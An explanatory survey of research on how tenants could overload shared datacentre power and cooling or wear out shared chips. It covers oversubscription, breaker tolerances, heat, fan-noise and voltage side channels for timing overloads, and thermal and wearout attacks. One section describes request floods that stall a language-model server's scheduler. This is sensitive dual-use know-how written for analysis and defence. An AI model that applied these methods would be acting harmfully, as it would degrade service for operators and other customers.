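# How cloud workloads could damage shared AI hardware, power and cooling

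## How tenants come to share power, cooling and hardware

A datacentre is a building that supplies many computers with electricity, cooling and network links. In a shared datacentre, some or all of those computers work for customers who own neither the building nor its power and cooling plant. These customers are called tenants, and the jobs they run, such as training an AI model or answering users' questions, are called workloads. Every workload draws current and gives off heat, and the equipment that supplies the current and removes the heat also serves others. Operators plan for this, and sharing usually causes no noticeable problems. However, a permitted workload can still push shared equipment beyond what its designers allowed for. This can happen by accident, but when a tenant does it on purpose, researchers call it a power attack.

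### Renting machines and renting space

In the cloud, the provider owns the machines and rents out their use. How much the tenant controls depends on the service. *Power Attack* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2014), an early study of the problem, compares three kinds. Under infrastructure as a service, the tenant has full control of virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that can share one physical server. Under platform as a service, the provider looks after the hardware and operating system, and the tenant supplies the application. Under software as a service, the tenant can only send requests to a program that the provider runs. Those requests still make a server work and draw power, but the tenant has much less control over how much.

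AI work runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which tenants can rent whole or in fractions. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tenant who rents a whole GPU has exclusive control of it for the length of the lease. Providers usually set quotas on how much of a facility one customer may occupy. The provider's software, called a scheduler, decides which machine runs each job and when, so cloud tenants ordinarily can't choose who shares their circuit.

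In colocation, by contrast, the tenant brings its own servers, and the operator supplies the space, power distribution and cooling. *A First Look at Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, by Islam, Ren and Wierman, points out that the operator therefore has no control over the tenants' machines and cannot slow them down when power runs short.

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that datacentres worldwide used 416 TWh of electricity in 2024, of which colocation and service providers used 144 TWh, or about 35%. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* uses different categories. It puts hyperscale companies (the largest cloud and internet firms) at 48% of capacity at the end of 2025, non-hyperscale colocation at 20%, and firms' own premises at 32%. Because hyperscale companies lease a little over 40% of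 their share, a customer's job can run on a cloud company's server in a landlord's building.

### The path of power and heat

In the typical layout that Xu and colleagues describe, electricity arrives from the grid at 60–400 kV, and a transformer outside the building lowers the voltage to 10–20 kV. A transfer switch connects the facility to either the grid or on-site diesel generators. Switchgear then lowers the voltage to 400–600 V and feeds the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), whose batteries supply power during short interruptions. Each UPS feeds several power distribution units (PDUs), which split the supply into branch circuits for the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside the rack, power supply units (PSUs) convert alternating current to direct current, and voltage regulators beside the processor lower the voltage to about one volt.

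Each conversion wastes some energy as heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives losses of 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the PSU and 8–12% in the voltage regulators. With these combined losses, 77–85% of the electricity entering this chain reaches the chips.

Each level of a data centre's power distribution has less capacity than the one above it. Xu and colleagues give 75–225 kW for a PDU and about 6 kW for a rack's branch circuit, though AI racks now need far more than 6 kW. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site where Meta runs about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. Meta uses the site itself rather than sharing it among tenants, but few operators have published so much about their electrical layout. Main switchboards of about 3 MW feed smaller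 switchboards, which feed panels of 197.5 kW. Each GPU rack is allowed 49.2 kW, so a panel can supply four at most. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues, so one rack could use a whole panel's capacity. With so few racks behind each breaker, a single customer's behaviour has more effect on the breaker's load.

Two features of the power chain reduce a workload's effect upstream. Capacitors in the PSU and UPS absorb the fastest variations in power, while slower ones pass through to the grid. Large sites also commonly run two independent feeds to the same equipment, which *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) treats as standard for modern hyperscale datacentres. Song and colleagues describe a move to distribution at 800 V direct current, which by NVIDIA's figures needs 45% less copper than 415 V alternating current and removes some conversion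 stages. Results from older server rooms may not apply to halls built this way.

Almost all the electricity a server uses ends up as heat. In an air-cooled room, air handlers push cold air into the aisles in front of the racks, the servers draw it in and blow it out hot at the rear, and the handlers take it back. According to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, the heat is then commonly carried away by chilled water to a central cooling plant or by a refrigerant to an outdoor condenser. Hot and cold air are often poorly separated. Islam and colleagues cite a 2014 industry survey in which almost 80% of datacentres had at least a quarter of their racks without any barrier between the two, and 20% had no barriers at all. Without full separation, some of one tenant's hot air reaches its neighbours' servers, which gives the neighbours a side channel, a physical trace that reveals how hard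 other tenants' machines are working.

Powerful AI chips need liquid cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) sorts the designs by how close the coolant comes to the chip. The coolant can cool the room's air, absorb exhaust heat at the back of the rack, or run through metal plates fixed to the processors. In this last design, air still cools the lower-power parts. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes the plumbing as two closed loops. One runs from the building's chiller to a coolant distribution unit, the other runs from that unit to the servers, and a heat exchanger passes heat between them without mixing the liquids. The pipes have a maximum flow, so tenants on the same loop share a limited amount of cooling, much as tenants on the same power feed share a limited amount of power.

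Cooling also competes with computing for electricity. Meta's planners set aside 2.7 MW of each main switchboard's capacity for computing equipment and 300 kW for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Ardestani and colleagues found that in summer the mechanical load could briefly exceed its planned level.

### Selling more power than the feed can carry

Power infrastructure costs US$10 to 25 for every watt delivered to computing equipment, according to Islam and colleagues. Much of it would sit idle if operators reserved enough for each customer's maximum, because customers rarely peak at the same time. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Google in which power peaked at 96% of rated capacity in individual racks but at only 72% across the whole datacentre. Based on those figures, Google could host 38% more servers on the same supply. Operators therefore use power oversubscription, which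 means selling more capacity or installing more equipment than the shared supply could support if everyone peaked at once.

Data center operators commonly oversubscribe power, meaning they sell or allocate more than they can supply at once. Islam and colleagues give 120% as the industry standard in colocation, so an operator with 200 kW sells 240 kW. Meta planned its GB200 site with 8% oversubscription. *PowerScale* (2026) describes how, as a result, training jobs at AI sites share a limited power budget with other workloads and slow down when their share shrinks. Operators can oversubscribe less with training than with inference (running a finished model to answer requests), because training uses nearly all the power set aside for it, as *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes.

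An operator might sell ten tenants 12 kW each, 120 kW in all, on a feed that can carry only 100 kW. If nine tenants draw 10 kW each and the tenth draws 7 kW, the total is 97 kW, which is within the feed's limit. When the tenth increases its draw to 12 kW, the total rises to 102 kW and exceeds the limit, even though every tenant is within its contract.

Colocation operators know this and add a further condition. Islam and colleagues describe contracts that keep a tenant's normal use below a set share of the capacity it has bought, for example 80%. In the example, that would be 9.6 kW each, or 96 kW for all ten, which is safe. But each tenant can still reach 12 kW now and then, so the feed is safe only if those peaks don't coincide.

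### Breakers, power caps and thermal throttling

Wires and transformers heat up gradually, so a circuit breaker does not cut the power as soon as the load exceeds the limit. It follows a trip curve, which allows a small overload for minutes and a large one for seconds. Ardestani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give approximate points on the curves for two levels of Meta's system.

| Equipment | Load above rating | Approximate behaviour |
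|---|---|---|
| Panel supplying racks | 10% | holds for 17 minutes |
| Panel supplying racks | 40% | trips in 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 15% | may trip in 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 20% | holds for about 45 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 100% | holds for about 30 seconds |

The tenth tenant in the example put the feed 2% over capacity. That is well below the smallest overload in the table, and a breaker might not trip for a long time. With all ten tenants at 12 kW, the feed would be 20% over, and the operator would have much less time to react. Islam and colleagues count an attack as successful when the load stays above capacity for five minutes, which they assume is long enough to trip a breaker. By Meta's figures, that is true for some overloads but not for others. The panel would not trip after five minutes at 10% over, for example.

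An overload can do harm even if no breaker trips. Where a site has two feeds, the spare one can take the excess, but this leaves the site without a backup, and one ordinary equipment failure can then bring the servers down. Islam and colleagues cite an estimate that losing redundancy raises the risk of an outage at a fully redundant site more than 280-fold.

To avoid tripping breakers, operators use power caps, which slow processors to keep their draw below a set level. Meta's software begins lowering GPU limits when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its capacity. It acts on a seven-second average because shorter spikes don't trip a breaker. How much a cap slows a GPU depends on where the cap is set. Ardestani and colleagues projected that cutting a GB200 from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would reduce its performance by 5%. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests on other GPUs that drew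 about 420 W each while a model processed a single reasoning request. A 400 W cap did not affect the speed, but a 300 W cap cut it by a factor of 3.1.

Chips also slow themselves down, through thermal throttling. When a chip produces heat faster than the cooling removes it and its temperature passes a threshold, it lowers its voltage and clock frequency to protect itself (*ETCInfer*, 2026). *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Amazon's training clusters, clock frequency fell by more than a quarter, from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz, as the temperature rose from 50 °C to 77 °C.

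### Why AI training rises and falls together

Oversubscription depends on different customers' peaks falling at different times. Suppose the power draw of each of N processors typically varies by s around its average. If the processors vary independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total varies by about s√N. If they all rise and fall together, the total varies by sN, which is a hundred times as much for 10,000 processors.

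Older computing loads mostly rise and fall independently of one another, but the GPUs in a large AI training job largely rise and fall together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint work by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains why. Training proceeds in repeated steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The GPUs then exchange and combine these results, and none of them can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. A GPU draws close to its rated maximum during the calculation and can fall almost to idle during the exchange. The drops may come about once a second or once in tens of seconds, depending on the job, with further pauses when the system saves a copy of the model. Because GPUs account for more than half of a server's power allowance, these swings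 change the power draw of the whole site. The paper puts them at tens of megawatts within a single datacentre in extreme cases.

Measurements support this pattern. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows that when eight servers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their power draw followed a square wave and fell at the same moments. *EasyRider* (2026) reports a near-instant 80% drop in power for one NVIDIA H100 GPU. This is consistent with the idle level of 20–25% of full power that Mughees and colleagues report for facilities.

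Not every training job behaves like this. When Alexakis and colleagues ran a well-optimised job on a single GPU, its power stayed nearly constant, while an unoptimised job alternated between high and low. Software that overlaps calculation with communication fills some of the gaps in power draw, though Choukse and colleagues say most large jobs still pause substantially to synchronise. Inference generally draws steadier power across a facility, because users send requests at random times. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create similar patterns, but Mughees and colleagues list "coordinated inference pipelines" beside training as a source of correlated swings.

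A facility with many tenants mixes all of these, and its total usually looks steady. Alexakis and colleagues modelled how steady it stays in three facilities with the same average demand but different mixes of jobs. Where one training job took up all the AI demand, power swung by 58% of the average from trough to peak. With many unrelated jobs, the swing was 12%. In the case they consider most realistic, three larger jobs carried 40% of the facility's demand, and the swing was 29% with no coordination between them. These modelled figures depend on the chosen mix of jobs, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Swings in demand average out across many small customers, and a few big customers can undo that smoothing.

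### The threat model and four kinds of harm

Research on deliberate misuse starts from a threat model, a statement of what the adversary can do. In the basic model, the adversary has a lawful account or a lawful lease on space and runs jobs that any customer might run, without breaking in or having privileged access. Xu and colleagues assume an outsider who uses the public service as a regular user. Ji and colleagues assume a "legitimate but malicious tenant" of GPUs. Islam and colleagues assume a colocation tenant with its own servers and rule out physical tampering. Alexakis and colleagues instead let their adversary exceed rental quotas under false identities, which is fraud, although the computing itself is still of a permitted kind.

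Ordinary security measures are poorly suited to such an adversary, since there is no intrusion to detect. Intent is also hard to establish. Alexakis and colleagues point out that innocent jobs can drift into the same oscillation, and that the two are hard to distinguish using information from the computing side alone. Still, the attack is harder than "lawful account" might suggest, since Xu and colleagues also assume that the adversary has many accounts, ample money and the ability to get work onto machines that share a breaker. Their study doesn't show how often those assumptions would hold.

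The possible results fall into four kinds, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

*Slowed service* means that processors run below their normal speed because of a cap or throttling, and recover when the cause goes away. The slowdown can spread well beyond the affected machine. Liu and colleagues describe how a single hot GPU can hold back an entire synchronised training job, because each processor has to wait for the slowest one.

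*Outage* means that equipment loses power or shuts down but still works afterwards. When a breaker trips, every server on its circuit loses power, no matter which tenant is using it.

*Faster wearout* is gradual ageing that makes failures or errors happen months or years earlier. *ETCInfer* links prolonged throttling to electromigration, the slow displacement of metal in a chip's wiring by electric current, and to fatigue in the chip's joints. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says that fast power oscillations put thermal and electrical stress on shared transformers and power electronics. Both papers describe mechanisms without measuring how much they shorten the hardware's life.

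*Permanent damage* means that something breaks and needs repair or replacement. In the most serious case Choukse and colleagues warn about, power swings match a natural frequency of a turbine-generator's shaft, which could make the shaft fatigue or fail. They present this as a risk to design against and do not report a training job breaking a turbine.

Protective devices prevent a worse harm by causing a milder one. Throttling slows a chip to keep it from overheating, and a breaker cuts power to keep the wiring from burning. An experiment that ends with a throttled processor or a tripped breaker is therefore good evidence of slowed service or an outage. If anything, it is evidence against permanent damage, because the protection worked.

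## Laboratory tests of overloaded power and cooling

### The 2014 power attack study

Xu and colleagues accidentally tripped a real breaker in 2014. They had set up four servers as a small rack in a room where 16 servers shared one breaker. While they were running a standard processor benchmark on the four, the breaker cut power to the whole room. Other users could run what they liked on the remaining 12 servers, and the paper gives neither the load on those machines nor the breaker's rating, so it is unclear how close the room already was to its limit. Still, ordinary computing on a quarter of the machines helped to cut power to all of them. During another test, one of the four servers overheated and failed. Xu and colleagues don't say whether it worked afterwards.

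The planned experiments measured how far a tenant could raise a machine's power draw. With every processor core fully busy, a single server drew about 150 W on one job and up to 175 W on another. Changing the settings of a second benchmark raised the same server's draw from under 150 W to nearly 190 W, with no change in processor or memory use. Some providers spread work across machines according to how busy the processors are, a method that would miss these differences in power draw.

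Xu and colleagues then tested each of the three kinds of cloud service. For platform as a service, the four-server rack's power draw rose by more than 30%. For software as a service, unusually demanding web requests raised one server's draw by 30–40%. For infrastructure as a service, the draw of a server hosting four virtual machines rose from about 180 W to above 230 W, but heavy computing accounted for only the first 20 W. The rest came from flooding one of the tenant's own virtual machines with network traffic, which few providers would permit.

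The provider's own maintenance can also cause power spikes. When Xu and colleagues moved running virtual machines between three busy servers, the servers' combined draw rose from 560 W to 640 W and stayed above 600 W for more than 15 seconds. They argue that this would trip a 600 W breaker, but that seems unlikely because 640 W is only 7% above the breaker's rating, and breakers tolerate small overloads for minutes.

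The researchers relied on simulation for anything larger than a server room. They modelled a Google site from public information and a 2011 record of its workload, and assumed that an attacker could raise power by 30%, as in the hardware tests. The simulated attacks tripped individual PDUs at both busy and quiet times. Software moved the lost work to other servers, and the site recovered from the first three failures. After the fourth, once demand rose again, the site could serve only about 53% of requests for some 11 hours. Attacks on the breaker for the whole site succeeded after 27 minutes at busy times and 182 minutes at ordinary times. They failed in quiet hours, even though the simulated attacker had access to every server.

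The simulation's published settings are inconsistent. They list 139,200 servers with a peak of 240 W each, or 33 MW in total, behind a site breaker rated at 1 MW. The simulation also models the breaker as a true-or-false check, which is cruder than a real trip curve. Its exact times and percentages therefore deserve little weight, but it makes it plausible that a PDU is easier to overload than a whole site and that spare servers reduce the impact.

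### Why timing matters in colocation

Later work studied colocation data centres, where contracts limit each tenant's normal power use. A tenant that ran at full power all day would break the contract, and the operator could cut its power or evict it. To cause an overload without breaking the contract, a tenant must reach its peak power use while its neighbours are also using a lot of power.

*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) uses a day's power record for four tenants to show how one tenant could overload a shared supply. The supply had a capacity of 200 kW, but the operator had sold the tenants a total of 240 kW. When all four behaved normally, their combined use never exceeded 200 kW. The researchers then altered the record so that one tenant used the full 30 kW it had paid for, ten minutes at a time, whenever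 this could cause an overload. Combined use then exceeded 200 kW five times in the day.

Such moments are short and irregular. A tenant who ran at full power at random times, for 10% of the time in total, would catch about 10% of them. The tenant can't read the operator's power meters, but any other sign of how much power the neighbours are drawing would help it time its attack, making an overload more likely. An operator who hides those signs can make the attacker rely more on guessing.

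### What heat, fan noise and voltage reveal

In the 2017 paper, Islam, Ren and Wierman used simulation alone to test the side channel created by warm air drifting over from neighbours' racks. They modelled a room of 48 racks with commercial airflow software and power records adapted from Facebook, Baidu and two public archives of computing jobs.

The simulated attacker caught only 3.9% of the opportunities when it relied on temperature readings alone, because nearby racks affect the readings far more than distant ones, and the attacker's own heat affects them too. When it also accounted for how air moved through the room, it caught 54% of the opportunities while attacking no more than 10% of the time. (The short version of the paper by Islam and colleagues gives 53%.) Its attempts succeeded 53% of the time by the five-minute standard described earlier. It achieved these results even though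 its airflow model was wrong by 20% on average.

Heat can take more than a minute to cross a room, and barriers between hot and cold air block much of it. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Some Like It Loud*, therefore used sound to detect when servers were drawing more power. Server fans spin faster as power rises, and microphones can pick up the change in fan noise once software filters out the much louder air conditioner. They ran experiments in a real datacentre room and simulated longer periods. Their attacker also detected 54% of the opportunities to attack, and 48% of its attempts succeeded.

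*Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) examined the power line that servers share. A circuit in each server's power supply shapes the current the server draws by switching on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which makes the current ripple slightly. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so a rippling current in the shared wiring produces a rippling voltage, which reaches every server on the line. The ripple grows stronger as a server draws more power.

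A receiver can separate the ripple from the mains supply because the ripple has a much higher frequency. The ordinary voltage level would not have worked, because the grid and the UPS made it vary by as much as 5 V, while the tenants' load changed it by only a few thousandths of a volt.

This study has the most detailed physical evidence of the three. Its measurements come from one small circuit, on which Islam and Ren ran 13 servers, divided among four tenants, for 12 hours. The strength of the ripple closely followed the power of each of the three innocent tenants, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The main result, however, comes from an artificial year of data, which they made by cutting those 12 hours into ten-minute pieces and shuffling them. In that data, the attacker caught 64% of the opportunities, and half of its attempts succeeded. To represent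 a large hall with a three-phase supply, they copied the measurements from the 13 servers 50 times, with some random variation.

| Signal | What it reveals | Delay | Opportunities caught | Attempts that succeeded | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Power of racks a few metres away | A minute or more | 54% | 53% | Barriers between hot and cold air |
| Fan noise | Fan speeds of nearby servers | A minute or more | 54% | 48% | Other noise; fans that don't follow server power |
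| Voltage ripple | Power of servers on the same line | About a second | 64% | 50% | Filters; direct-current supply |

Islam and Ren write that voltage allows about twice as many successful attacks as heat or sound. But their figure for voltage, more than 80%, comes from a test in which the attacker did not have to pause between attempts, while the attacker in the heat study did. With pauses, the figure is 64% for voltage, compared with 54% for heat, and the two studies also used different rooms.

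A success rate of one half is still much better than chance, because opportunities made up 7.5% of the artificial year and random attempts would have succeeded about that often. Failed attempts also matter to the defender, since each adds to a record of the same tenant running at full power while the room was busy. An operator who keeps records could look for that pattern, though an honest customer with similar working hours might show it too.

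### What an overload does to a site with two feeds

All three studies define success as exceeding the planned capacity, even if no breaker trips. The fan-noise study by Islam and colleagues gives an example of how a site with spare equipment then loses its protection against a failure. Two supply paths share the load equally, and each can carry 200 kW. If the total load is 200 kW, either path can carry all of it when the other fails. If the total is 220 kW, both paths work normally until one fails, which overloads the other.

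Islam, Ren and Wierman estimate how much an overload raises the risk of an outage at a site with two complete supplies that is normally down 0.005% of the time. If the supplies fail independently, the chance that both are down is the product of their separate chances, so each is down √0.00005 of the time, or about 0.7%. During an overload, the site goes down if either supply fails, and the chance of that is about 1.4%. This is roughly 280 times the normal 0.005%, which matches the increase in risk mentioned earlier. If the site is overloaded for 5% of the year, its expected downtime rises from 0.44 hours to 6.6 hours.

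This result assumes that the supplies fail independently, but a flood or a design fault could disable both. If shared causes explain some of the site's downtime, each supply must be more reliable on its own than the calculation assumes, and an overload adds less risk. The result also depends on the assumed 5%, which fits an attacker who runs at full power 10% of the time and succeeds in about half of its attempts, but only if the operator lets this go on all year.

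For a site with no spare equipment, the researchers treat every overload as an outage, and expected downtime rises from 29 to 465 hours a year. The 465-hour figure is probably too high, because their simulated bursts last ten minutes and a Meta panel would withstand a 10% overload for longer than that. Their estimates of financial loss, millions of dollars a year for a 1 MW site, depend on the same assumptions.

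### Overloading shared cooling

*Reduced Cooling Redundancy* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) applied similar reasoning to heat. Operators had begun to run warmer rooms because raising the supply air temperature by 1 °C saves 2–5% of cooling power. A warmer room leaves less margin when servers suddenly give off more heat.

Their physical measurements come from one 16-core server in a room at about 21 °C. Its exhaust air warmed from about 30 °C at idle to 39 °C under heavy load. As in the 2014 study, processor utilization was a poor guide. Two jobs with the same utilization differed by almost 70 W in power and almost 7 °C in exhaust temperature. This is evidence that a workload can heat a server, but it does not show that a tenant can overload a room.

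The evidence for rooms and whole sites comes from an airflow simulation. Running hot jobs on fewer than 2% of the simulated datacentre's servers seriously worsened conditions throughout it, raised its cooling costs and, in the worst cases, made the cooling fail. The review *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) repeats the 2% figure without mentioning that it came from a simulation, so readers could easily mistake it for a measurement.

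In *A First Look at Thermal Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, Shao, Islam and Ren simulated how fast a room heats up when its cooling falls short. The room had two racks and enough cooling for 8 kW. One tenant's servers gave off 3 kW more heat than its contract allowed, using extra power from batteries inside the servers. In three minutes, the air entering the servers rose from 27 °C to about 33 °C, which is above the limit for enterprise servers set by ASHRAE, the professional body for heating and cooling engineers. They did not model what happened to the servers afterwards, but slowdown or shutdown is likely.

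The batteries matter because operators usually size cooling to match the power supply and use the power meter to check both, but the meter does not register heat from a battery. This weakness is specific to colocation, where tenants bring their own hardware. Cloud customers can't put batteries in the provider's servers, so limiting power in a cloud data center also limits heat.

The same simulation shows that barriers between hot and cold air can work well against one problem but fail against another. Islam, Ren and Wierman recommend these barriers because their attacker did little better than chance when the barriers held back 99% of the drifting heat. In the room that Shao and colleagues simulated, such barriers returned all the hot air to an air conditioner that was already overloaded. It then supplied equally warm air to every server, so the operator could not tell from the temperature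 sensors which tenant was responsible.

### Whether ordinary power management is enough

An undated opinion piece from DatacenterDynamics accepts that a hostile workload could in theory overload a datacentre, but argues that operators can already prevent it. They can stop adding virtual machines to an area when its power distribution unit is nearly full. They can also set power budgets for racks and rooms and slow the processors to stay within them, which the piece says "fundamentally defeats" the attack. Redundant equipment also often leaves an estimated 120–250% of the nominal limit available.

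Xu and colleagues found power caps too slow to prevent a breaker from tripping. A control system for a whole datacentre could take two minutes or more to collect readings and send out new limits, and it might need six such rounds, or 12 minutes, to bring power back down. A breaker with a 25% overload could trip within two minutes. The researchers also warned that caps encourage operators to oversubscribe power more heavily, which leaves less margin if the caps fail.

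The argument about speed is now much weaker, at least for the best-equipped operators. Meta's power caps act on a seven-second average, which leaves time for several corrections before a panel trips, even when it is 40% overloaded. With caps this fast, a power attack should usually slow service rather than cause an outage. That is a much milder harm, though it can affect customers who did nothing unusual.

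Later researchers also doubt that the 2014 cloud attack would be easy to carry out. Islam and Ren point out that an attacker would need many virtual machines on the same PDU, and that cloud operators often randomise their placement. Their own argument is about colocation, where the reply from DatacenterDynamics is weaker because the operator has no power caps to apply and can't cut a tenant's power while the tenant keeps to its contract.

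The point about redundancy is partly right, because spare capacity can prevent an immediate outage. The 2014 simulation did not account for this, since it treated any overload as a trip. But once the spare capacity is in use, the site has no backup, as the example of the two supply paths showed.

### What carries over to liquid-cooled GPU halls

These experiments used ordinary processors, mostly in air-cooled rooms, so their percentages don't apply to a modern AI hall. Heat and fan noise should reveal less there because liquid removes most of the heat from the main chips, leaving less for the fans to remove. Air still cools the other parts, so some signal may remain. Tenants on the same coolant loop might also affect one another's coolant temperature, but none of these studies tested that.

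The voltage ripple depends on how the hall distributes power. In 2018, Islam and Ren argued that direct-current distribution could remove the ripple because servers would no longer need the circuit that causes it, but they did not expect the industry to switch soon. Song and colleagues describe such a switch, to 800 V direct current, but its effect on the ripple still needs testing.

Other findings probably understate the problem for GPUs. The servers in the 2014 rack drew over 60% of their peak power when idle, so their draw could not double even at full load. AI facilities idle at 20–25% of full power, so their draw can rise four- or fivefold. Xu and colleagues anticipated this risk with the example of a rack limited to 2,000 W, which could hold 12 servers that each drew 160 W under a light load. If more efficient servers drew only 40 W under the same load, an operator might install 50.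 Doubling the load on those 50 would take the rack to 4,000 W.

Timing may also matter less in a GPU hall. In the heat study, a tenant with a larger share of the room's power had more opportunities to cause an overload. Where only a few racks share a breaker, a large customer has less need to know about its neighbours' power use.

Heat builds up faster because there is much more of it in one place. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.2 kJ. Suppose the loop cooling a 200 kW rack holds 100 kg of water, a round number for illustration. If the cooling falls 10% short, 20 kW of heat stays in the loop and warms the water by 10 °C in three and a half minutes. If the cooling stops completely, the same rise takes 21 seconds. The metal in the loop would absorb some of the heat and slow the warming a little.

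A person could not react in 21 seconds, so the outcome depends on automatic protection. The chips would throttle first and might then shut down, so the most likely harms are slower service and outages. Shao and colleagues simulated a small air-cooled room, so their results provide little evidence of how well that protection would work in a shared liquid-cooled hall.

### Costly requests to hosted language models

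Many people use AI through a hosted language model and never rent a machine. Much like the web users in the 2014 study, they can only send requests, but some requests make the model produce very long answers. Enough of these requests might strain the building's power and cooling as well as the service.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how hostile requests designed to lengthen the model's answers affect other users. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one NVIDIA L40S GPU with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Even when 50–75% of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for the first token (a word or piece of a word) and about 7% longer for each later token.

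The effect was small because such programs process a batch of requests together on a GPU and admit a new one as soon as any of them finishes. A very long answer occupies one place in the batch, while shorter requests use the others in turn.

Wang and colleagues then found a more effective attack, which targets the scheduler, the part of the serving program that decides which requests get GPU memory. When that memory is full, new requests have to wait, and the program may interrupt running requests and later redo some of their work. In the worst results, the wait for the first token was 75–742 times as long as in normal use.

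This is strong evidence of slowed service, but Wang and colleagues measured delay, not a facility's power or temperature. A longer queue doesn't necessarily mean a higher power draw, because a GPU that is already busy can't draw much more, and requests waiting in the queue use no computing. The closest evidence of physical strain from requests is still the 2014 web-server test, in which one machine's power draw rose by 30–40%.

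An overload would require many GPUs on the same feed to go from low to high load at the same time. This is conceivable because operators can oversubscribe power more heavily for inference than for training, and a flood of requests could make an inference hall unusually busy. To test this, researchers would need to measure power at the PDU while sending compute-intensive requests to many GPUs at once, with the provider's usual request limits and power caps on.

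## Models and tests of harm to chips, memory and storage

A cloud workload can affect the chip, memory or drive it runs on, which goes to another customer when the lease ends. The workload may age the part until it no longer works properly, or it may corrupt data without damaging the part. Most of the evidence that a customer could speed up ageing comes from models, but researchers have corrupted data on real GPUs.

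### How use slows a transistor

A processor's logic is made of transistors that switch on and off. Each transistor starts to conduct properly at a threshold voltage. While it stays on, some charge gets trapped at the edge of the insulating layer beneath its control terminal and raises that threshold. This ageing, called negative-bias temperature instability, mainly affects one of the two transistor types in logic chips, and heat speeds it up. It partly reverses when the transistor turns off, because some of the charge escapes.

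A higher threshold makes a logic gate (a few transistors that compute one simple function) slower. In the standard approximation, the gate's delay is proportional to V/(V − Vₜ)^1.3, where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ the threshold. With an illustrative supply of 0.8 V, raising the threshold from 0.3 V to 0.33 V makes the gate about 8% slower.

On each tick of a chip's clock, a signal leaves one storage cell, passes through a chain of gates and must reach the next storage cell before the following tick. At 1.25 GHz, the signal has 0.8 billionths of a second to arrive. If ageing makes it late, the second cell keeps its old value and the program carries on with a wrong bit.

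Designers therefore leave spare time, called a guardband or timing margin, on every path. They can also raise the supply voltage to make up for the lost speed. But the extra voltage wastes power for most of the chip's life, and the heat it produces speeds up ageing.

### A program modelled to wear out one path

Transistors age while they are on, so a program that keeps the same ones on for long periods ages them faster than their neighbours. In *MAGIC* (2015), Karimi and colleagues used this effect to age the slowest path in a small processor core, which would make the whole core fail. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) models a narrower attack, in which a program with only an ordinary user's rights ages one chosen path in the unit that does decimal arithmetic. The core would keep running but return some wrong answers, including to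 other people's programs.

The researchers simulated the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine, an open processor design based on the public RISC-V instruction set, using a library of 14-nanometre components. The path they studied had 25 gates. They defined normal wear as the average over a set of standard scientific programs. Of the six attack programs they modelled, the most damaging wore the path out 7.1 times as fast as normal use, which would cut a five-year life to about eight months. Another did little more harm than ordinary software.

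A sevenfold shorter life does not require sevenfold faster slowing. In the model, the added delay grows as time to the power 1/6:

added delay = C × t^(1/6)

The constant C depends on temperature and on how much of the time each transistor is on. If the attack raises C by 39%, the path uses up the same margin at the time t when 1.39 × t^(1/6) = T^(1/6), where T is the path's normal life. Raising both sides to the sixth power gives t = T/1.39⁶, or about T/7.2.

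Under the same formula, half of the slowing happens in the first 1/64 of the chip's life, about a month out of five years. After that the margin shrinks very slowly, so a modest increase in the rate of slowing makes the chip fail years earlier. For the same reason, a designer could restore the full five years by widening a 10% margin to about 14%, which would make the clock only 3–4% slower.

Mashburn and colleagues also checked the result using component models that include two years of ageing. In these models, the path's delay grew by 13.0%, more than the 10% margin they assumed. The formula gives a similar figure, nearly 12% at two years, if normal wear uses up the 10% margin in five years. However, both methods model the same ageing process, and nobody aged a chip to check them.

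The estimate of eight months for the attack also depends on the baseline. One of the ordinary scientific programs, cactusADM, wore the path 3.39 times as fast as the average. By the same arithmetic, a customer who ran only cactusADM would wear out a five-year chip in about 18 months. A careful manufacturer would presumably set the margin for programs like that one. If the chip could run cactusADM for five years, the attack would take about two years and five months.

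To use this method, an attacker would also need the detailed circuit design and its timing. These are available for an open design, but for a commercial GPU the attacker would have to get them from the maker or reconstruct them from the chip. The attacker's program would also have to occupy the same physical core for months, and the victim's work would then have to run on that core. Cloud schedulers decide both, and any pause gives the transistors time to recover.

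Researchers disagree about how easy such a program would be to detect. Mashburn and colleagues argue that it looks like harmless arithmetic and estimate that it draws about as much power as ordinary software. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, write that workload-based ageing attacks usually depart from normal operation and that anomaly detection would probably catch them.

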